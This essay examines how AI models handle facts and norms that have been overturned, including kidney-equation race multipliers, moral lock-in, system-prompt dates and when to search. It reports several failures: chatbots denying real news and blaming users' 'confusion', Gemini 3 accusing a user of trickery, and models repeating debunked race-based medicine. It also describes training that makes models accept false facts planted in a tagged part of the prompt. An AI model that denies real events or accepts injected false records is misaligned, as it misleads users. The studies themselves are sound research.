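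| The term "mental retardation" | The US Congress in 2010, through Rosa's Law | Replacement by "intellectual disability" in certain federal laws |
| "He" for a person of unknown sex | Style guides, at different times | One entry for each guide, binding only its users |
| Parents smacking children | Some legislatures, starting with Sweden's in 1979 | The law in each country; the moral question stays open |
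| "Person with autism" or "autistic person" | Nobody | Both terms, with who prefers which |

The citator method works well for the first two rows, though the scope of each entry matters. Rosa's Law changed a term without changing who qualifies for help. The Supreme Court used the old term in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), so a model should keep it when quoting that decision and use the new term in its own sentences. In the last row, neither term has replaced the other, so neither should be marked as overturned.

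### The kidney equation

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard 2009 equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine on average at the same GFR. An older equation raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

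Take a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg per decilitre. A GFR that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease.

| Equation | If the man is Black | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 63 | 54 |
| 2021 | 58 | 58 |

Under the 2009 equation, the same blood test result put a white man below the threshold and a Black man above it, which could delay the Black man's treatment.

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the use of race in estimating kidney function. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force worked for ten months and then recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation without race. The recommendation came in September 2021, but hospitals and laboratories changed at different times. *A Health System Framework for Addressing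 Structural Racism* reports that the hospital group Mass General Brigham had dropped race before the national recommendation. In 2023, about a third of the laboratories in a College of American Pathologists survey had still not adopted the new creatinine equation.

The change also depends on the country. *Prevalence of Hyperkalemia in a Contemporary European Cohort* explains that Spain and many other European countries use the 2009 equation without the race multiplier. The European kidney and laboratory medicine associations oppose the 2021 equation for their populations because it overestimates GFR in white Europeans by about 6 points. A record that marked the whole 2009 equation as obsolete would therefore mislead a Spanish doctor. The task force ended the use of the multiplier, and the switch to the new equation applies to the United States.

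Accuracy alone could not settle the choice between the equations, because it also depended on which errors are more acceptable, and for whom. In the study behind the new equation, the 2009 version overestimated GFR by 3.7 points in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 points in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects to the change, arguing that the old formulas led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR, and that the new one is projected to remove a chronic kidney disease diagnosis from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults. The record should list this as dissent, but it does not change what American laboratories are supposed to do.

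### Do models still use race?

For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues put nine questions to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude between May and August 2023. They asked each question five times, and two physicians checked all the answers for debunked claims about race. When asked how to calculate estimated GFR, both OpenAI models sometimes included race and gave false statements about muscle mass as the reason. When asked about lung capacity, the models gave race-based answers only if the question mentioned a Black man or woman. All four models described racial differences in skin thickness that do not exist, but they correctly rejected the claim that white people have larger brains.

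These are different kinds of error. The kidney advice was outdated, since it had been standard until 2021. Most of the training data for the OpenAI models ended in September 2021, the month of the task force's recommendation, so it could have included little about the change. The claims about skin were never true, and some of the equations the models produced were made up.

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* later tested two medical models from Google on the same nine questions. It reports that the newer model, Med-PaLM 2, answered the questions on lung capacity and brain size without inappropriate racial claims, but some of the problems that Omiye and colleagues had described remained.

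Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the effect more precisely. They invented 20,000 patients, gave each model their age, sex, creatinine level and race, and asked for an estimated GFR. They then fitted the standard equation to the replies to find the multiplier each model was in effect applying to Black patients:

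| Source | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| 2021 equation | 1 (none) |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4 reproduced the old rule almost exactly, and Claude exaggerated it. Listing race among the inputs may have encouraged the models to use it, but a doctor who pastes in a patient's record would include race too. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026. A tester could easily run one by submitting the same patient twice and changing only the race. Any consistent difference between the two estimates is an error under the American standard.

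### When no body decides

Developers could have a chatbot respond in one of three ways when a parent asks whether it is acceptable to smack a child who misbehaves.

**A model should describe who holds which norm, when and where.** It could say that Sweden has banned smacking since 1979, that American parents may still do it legally, and that the American Academy of Pediatrics advises against it. Each statement has a place and a source that someone can check, so a supersession record can support the answer. Describing who holds a norm also keeps minorities visible. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) acknowledges that its method, which treats the most common answer as the norm, overlooks disagreement among respondents. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that written principles for a model should carry a society's disagreements from one version to the next instead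 of settling them in a single text.

A model can't always list the competing views neutrally, because many tasks force a choice. A model drafting a school's letter, for example, has to write either "autistic pupils" or "pupils with autism". A neutral list can also make a norm look respectable when nearly everyone has rejected it for good reasons, as with the defence of slavery.

**A model could follow the prevailing norm of the user's setting.** The case for this is strongest for professional standards, since an American laboratory and a Spanish one need different kidney equations. It also keeps a few companies from applying their own society's manners to everyone else.

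The model has to find out what the norm is. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) warns of a "democratic lag", in which models reflect past majorities, and asks whether a model trained before the #MeToo movement should inform legal judgments in 2025. Surveys do not fully solve this. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Within two weeks, people changed their answer to an identical choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some had probably reconsidered and others were tired or undecided, but the answers alone do not show which. A local majority can also be cruel, and a model that repeats a hostile town's opinion serves a gay teenager there badly.

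**A model should reason about which norm is better.** In a slaveholding society, a model that followed the prevailing norm would have defended slavery, and one that only described opinion would not have opposed it. Many norms also rest on factual claims, such as the claim about skin thickness, which a model can check.

Moral conclusions can't be checked against an answer key, though, and a chatbot's arguments can change what people think. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a persuasive chatbot discussed four moral scenarios with participants and made their judgments either stricter or more lenient, and the shifts persisted at a later measurement. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found only a temporary shift in people's priorities, so the effect may depend on whether the chatbot is trying to persuade. A chatbot's moral errors may also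 matter more than a newspaper columnist's, because chatbots hold private conversations with hundreds of millions of people.

When a user asks what is acceptable, the safest default is for the model to describe the relevant norms, because this is the only one of these approaches whose answers someone can check against a record. Work governed by a published professional standard should follow that standard. Moral argument is most defensible when the user has asked for it and can see that it is an argument.

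### Whether models could hold back moral change

Models that keep repeating an old norm to people who are starting to question it might slow or stop the change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests how this could happen. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them back. The users take this as independent support and become more confident, and the next version of the model learns from their more confident opinions.

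In their mathematical version, many users and one model try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user gives the model's opinion a weight *λ₂* relative to their own, and the model gives each user's opinion a weight *λ₁*. The group becomes stuck on a false answer if:

*number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1*

With 100 users, weights of 0.1 give exactly 1, so slightly higher weights are enough. But the users in this model never talk to one another, and the quantity has a true value, which a disputed norm may lack.

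The researchers also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. Opinions converged near one extreme on each of four topics taken from an online debating forum. The simulated people received no new evidence, though new evidence is one of the things that changes people's minds in real life.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over time, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the results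 preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. The measure tracks what people bring up with a chatbot, which can narrow even if their beliefs don't change.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model personal assistants that pull users towards the values they used to hold. If society's norms drift at a steady speed, a user trails behind them by:

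*lag = (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)*

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user adapts to society. With the paper's default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40 time steps, versus 20 with no pull. Raising *λ* to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24, so an assistant that keeps up with its user adds much less lag. These results follow from the assumptions, chiefly that an assistant pulls people backwards and that society has one best set of values at any time. Under the second assumption, someone who resists a wave of persecution counts as badly adapted.

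Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to build models that keep up with moral change or anticipate it. They trained versions of Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the time, and measured each model's values with 5,104 questions. They then compared retraining a model on each century's values in turn with projecting the trend in those values. If approval of a practice fell from 60% to 50% in one century, for example, the second strategy would set the model's target below 50%.

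The table gives the best score for each strategy, using two standard methods of training on human preferences, RLHF and DPO. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Test | RLHF, latest values | RLHF, projected values | DPO, latest values | DPO, projected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow changing values | 4.28 | 6.75 | 7.03 | 6.68 |
| Predict later values | 23.25 | 29.49 | 31.68 | 30.07 |
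| Model and people influence each other | 38.65 | Failed | 36.65 | 38.96 |

The projected values shown here use the more elaborate of two forecasting methods; the simpler one usually did worse. Neither strategy consistently does better, and the researchers describe the results as exploratory. They also concede that their historical models only partly reflect the values of their periods. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. Nearly all the historical texts are in English. More seriously, the prediction test rewards closeness to the values of later centuries, so it counts whatever came later as progress. That is easy to accept for the abolition of slavery, but it gives a model no way to recognise a change for the worse.

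### When a developer replaces its own principles

AI companies also write norms for their models and later revise them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 the company replaced it with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a longer document meant to help the model apply broad principles with judgment. The announcement makes clear who changed the norms and when, but not whether the old principles still affect the model.

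According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible answers, which can then be used to train later versions. Any such material left over from the 2023 principles could pass them on to a new model unless someone filters it out. There appears to be no public test of whether this has happened.

Comparing an old model with a new one would not settle it, because behaviour shifts for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

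*Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) shows that outdated training can also have no visible effect. Salas trained one version of Qwen3 14B on an old policy and another on its replacement, with incompatible answers for 32 cases. The two versions gave identical plans on all 80 test questions. Those questions didn't mention the policy in force, so they may not have tested the difference between the policies. A better test would use cases where the old and new principles require different answers, and would include a model trained only on the new ones for comparison.

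Salas recommends rechecking every training example against the current policy, not just the examples that a record links to the change. In a separate simulation of six policy amendments, a complete record of links found all 40 cases in which an amendment had made an example outdated. The record found 34 when it was missing one important link for each amendment.

A developer could also keep the principles outside the weights. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to revise its answers using whatever principles appear in its input, with a different set chosen at random for each training question. Replacing a principle then means editing a text file, which takes much less work than retraining, but the developer still has to make sure that every product loads the new file.

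## What the model should say and when it should look something up

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot on 1 December 2026 whether a federal judge must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The supersession record for *Chevron* has everything a good answer needs, but the model still has to put it into words:

| Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|
| Yes. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Laws can change, so please consult a professional. | No. The Supreme Court ended that rule on 28 June 2024, when it overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions still stand. I checked this on 1 December 2026. |

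The warning in the poor answer would fit any legal question, so although it looks careful, it gives the lawyer no specific reason to doubt this answer. The good answer covers what ended the rule, when it ended, and how much of the earlier law survived, all of which the lawyer can check.

### Wording the answer

A question about the past needs the historical answer. If the lawyer asks how a judge should have treated an agency's reading in 2010, the model should explain the *Chevron* rule first and add briefly that it ended in 2024.

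An answer needs an as-of date if the fact could have changed since the model's information was current. "Keir Starmer was prime minister at the end of May 2026" is still true in December, while "Keir Starmer is prime minister" is false. Facts that don't change don't need a date, and people who see "this may be out of date" under every answer will soon stop noticing it.

When only part of a claim has been overturned, the model should say which part. For beta-blockers, it should explain which patients the 2025 Australian guideline covers and that American advice differs. For a retracted paper, it should explain why the journal retracted it, and then whether other evidence supports the finding.

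If the model cannot tell whether a fact still holds, it can give its last known answer, the date of that answer and a place to check. A bare "I don't know" would leave out what it has learned.

OpenAI (2025) takes a similar position on hedging in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the spec, models should answer plainly where no valid opposing view exists and be open about uncertainty elsewhere. The spec also counts deliberately withholding information that would change a user's understanding as a form of lying. By that standard, a model that has the record for *Loper Bright* in its input should not omit it to keep an answer short.

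In March 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats. This is welcome if the caveats were like the one in the poor answer above. A developer making such a change should check that the model still warns about facts that may have changed.

### Taking the date from the system

A model has no built-in way to tell the date, and its training text ends before anyone uses it. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It would not accept that the year was 2025, and accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it had access to current information, it apologised and, as BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025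 and hilarity ensued* reports, described "a massive case of temporal shock".

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a version of this mistake that is easier to miss. An AI newsletter writer asked the model to edit nonfiction about recent events. A summary of its reasoning showed that it treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The editing may have been fine, but a model that mistakes real events for fiction has little reason to check them. Both stories are anecdotes about one model, so they don't show how often this happens.

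The usual remedy is to put the date in the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before each conversation. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's software fills in the current date and time automatically. Anthropic also gives the model's cutoff there as the end of May 2026 and asks the model to answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" when talking to someone from the current date. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the date appears only near the end of the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. This saves computing power because the company can reuse its processing of everything before the first words that change.

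The cutoff in the prompt has to be right too. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reports that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, attributed this to its system prompt and would not state later facts reliably. Another user got the model to give news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. *Stealth Model Swap?* reports the same June 2024 date from GPT-5.5. Models often misreport their cutoffs, so these replies don't prove what the system prompts contain. But a model that relies on such a date will withhold a year or more of what it has learned.

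Some developers don't want the company to supply a date at all. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* is a complaint that OpenAI adds one to developers' prompts, so the same test has a different input each day.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about later events

If someone asks about a current office holder, Anthropic wants Claude Opus 5 to give its latest information, note that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. The model should mention its cutoff only when relevant, and should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it cannot verify. The April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, explain that the model cannot verify such claims without the search tool.

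The November prompt also contains what are in effect two supersession records. One records that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Claude's training data ended before this, so the company describes the events and tells Claude to confirm them if asked, and to look for newer information when it can search. The other records that the eating disorder helpline of NEDA, an American organisation, no longer operates, and names another to recommend instead. A company can handle a few important changes this way, but it cannot fit thousands into every conversation.

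When a parent asks about the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to rely on memory at all. Claude should find the product's label online and check it against an official copy. If it can't, it should give no number and refer the parent to the printed label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

Outsiders can read how Claude should word an answer it cannot check, but not the full rules for when it should search. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompts apply to some chats with web search turned off, and the company does not publish the ones for chats with search turned on. Under Opus 4.7's published prompt, the model should use any tool that could supply missing information before asking the user for it. An unofficial copy from elvec1o, in *Claude Opus 4.7*, also has a section called "search_first" near the top.

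### Denying what happened after the cutoff

ChatGPT's denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture in January 2026 shows why the wording matters. It wrote "That didn't happen" and blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes WIRED as saying it tested free, default versions because most people use those. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that the AI search service Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

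Perplexity replied that no invasion of Venezuela had taken place and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) criticises the reply for implying that someone had misled the user, but calls it technically accurate because of the date. That is too generous, because the date makes only the statement about Maduro's office true, and the denial of the invasion was false.

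Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. WIRED described such errors as expected from models with old training data. CJR argues that they are a product defect when a company advertises live web search and its product doesn't search for the answer to an obvious news question. CJR's argument is stronger, because ChatGPT answered correctly two days later by searching.

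Even without a search, ChatGPT should not have denied the report. Its training data ended in September 2024 and would have been the same whether or not the United States captured Maduro in 2026, so the data was no evidence either way. The model could have given that cutoff date and said it could not confirm the report.

### How often models guess

Models differ widely in how readily they admit ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly:

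*guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)*

The first figure below comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
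| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. For every 100 such questions, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59 and declined 41, while Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4.

The test does not test for outdated facts separately. A model that declines most questions about obscure subjects may still confidently name a former football coach as the current one. A low guessing rate is a good sign, but the model still needs to be tested on facts that have changed.

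### When to search

A model's uncertainty is an unreliable guide to when it should search. In tests by Elbadry and colleagues, an alarm based on uncertainty missed between 37% (Llama 3.1) and 72% (Qwen2.5) of outdated answers. Developers with access to a model's activations could use the internal drift signal instead. Anyone else can estimate the risk that an answer is outdated from its subject and the time since the model's training cutoff.

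As in the earlier estimate for a football coach, suppose changes arrive at a steady rate, with an average of *m* years between them. For a coaching post with *m* = 2 years, the chance of a change in any one month is about 1 in 24, so the chance of 18 months without a change is about (1 − 1/24)¹⁸, or 46%. Dividing the time into ever shorter steps gives an exact formula for the chance that the fact has changed after *t* years:

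*chance of change = 1 − e^(−t ÷ m)*

Eighteen months after the cutoff, this is 53% for the coaching post and 7% for a rule with *m* = 20. *m* can be estimated from dated records. For example, the UK changed its prime minister five times in the ten years to July 2026, so *m* for the office was about two years over that period, the same as for the coaching post.

The model should search when:

*chance of error × cost of an error > cost of searching*

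A search costs a few seconds and some computing power. The cost of an error depends on what the person will do with the answer. If a change since the cutoff is the only source of error, the model should start searching after this much time:

| Cost of an error | Coaching post (*m* = 2) | Rule (*m* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost of a search | 17 months | 14 years |
| 20 times | 5 weeks | 1 year |
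| 1,000 times | 18 hours | 1 week |

The harm an error could do can matter more than how fast the subject changes. A football fan settling a bet can probably accept an answer from memory for a while after the cutoff, but a parent measuring out medicine can't. Anthropic's rule on children's doses fits the bottom row, where the model should nearly always search.

The model may also have been wrong at the cutoff. If it had a 95% chance of being right then, as estimated earlier, including this possibility raises the chance of error after 18 months from 53% to 55% for the coaching post and from 7% to 12% for the rule. Searching can also produce wrong answers. If 10% of answers would still be wrong after a search, searching lowers the error on the rule by only 2 percentage points, and the decision to search should be based on that reduction rather than the full 12%.

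Many facts change at irregular intervals, so a known date, such as an election or the start of a new tax year, is a better guide to when to search than an average rate of change. If the model has learned that a fact is about to change, it should search soon after the expected date. The question can also suggest that something has changed. If someone asks why the United States captured a foreign president, the model has a strong reason to check the news.

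### When a user says that something was overturned

Users can also be wrong about what has changed. A model that agrees with whatever they say will avoid denying real events but will accept false claims.

Take the rule with a 7% chance of having changed. Suppose that when it really has changed, half of the users who ask about it mention the change, and that when it hasn't, 1% wrongly say it has. A user's report of a change is then true with a probability of:

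*(0.07 × 0.5) ÷ (0.07 × 0.5 + 0.93 × 0.01) = 0.79*

If 10% of users wrongly report a change, the chance that there was one drops to 27%. These rates are invented, but in both cases the user's report raises the chance of a change well above 7%, so the model should search before deciding whether to agree.

If the model cannot search, its reply should depend on the date of the supposed change. Suppose a user falsely claims that the Supreme Court overruled *Loper Bright* in October 2026. A model with a cutoff of May 2026 should reply that the decision was good law in May and that it cannot confirm a later overruling. If the user says the overruling happened in early 2025, the model should disagree, because its training data would almost certainly mention such a major decision.

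Models tend to follow what is in their input, as the experiments with false documents showed, and training can strengthen this tendency. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to treat facts in a tagged part of the prompt as true, then tested them on 50 facts from two public datasets. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, models from three families answered as if 74% to 100% of the facts were true, without citing the prompt. In another comparison, the share rose from about 16% after training on 100 facts to about 60% after training on 4,000. When the facts were rewritten as news articles or policy documents, formats the models had not seen in training, the share was still at least 69% for Qwen3 8B and Llama.

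A developer could use the same training to make a model accept genuine supersession records. But the models learned to use the facts without citing them, and a good answer should name what overturned a claim so that the user can check it. Someone could also insert false records, so a product should accept records only from a part of the input that users cannot write to. Anthropic already warns Claude to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message, because users can tag their own text as coming from Anthropic.

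OpenAI's August 2026 update to its Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". There appears to be no published test that measures both errors, denying real changes and accepting false ones, on comparable facts. Such a test could pair real changes with invented ones and have a user assert each in the same words. These would be the right replies:

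| When the change supposedly happened | If the change is real | If the change is false |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | Agree | Disagree |
| After the cutoff, with search | Agree and give the source | Disagree and give the source |
| After the cutoff, without search | Give the last known answer and say that it may have changed | Give the last known answer and say that it may have changed |

For the first two rows, one score can combine both errors:

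*score = share of real changes accepted − share of false changes accepted*

A model that accepts 95% of the real changes and 60% of the false ones scores 0.35. A model that accepts all of them or none of them scores 0. The last row needs a separate score for how often the model declines to take a side, because without a search it has no evidence to tell a real change from a false one.
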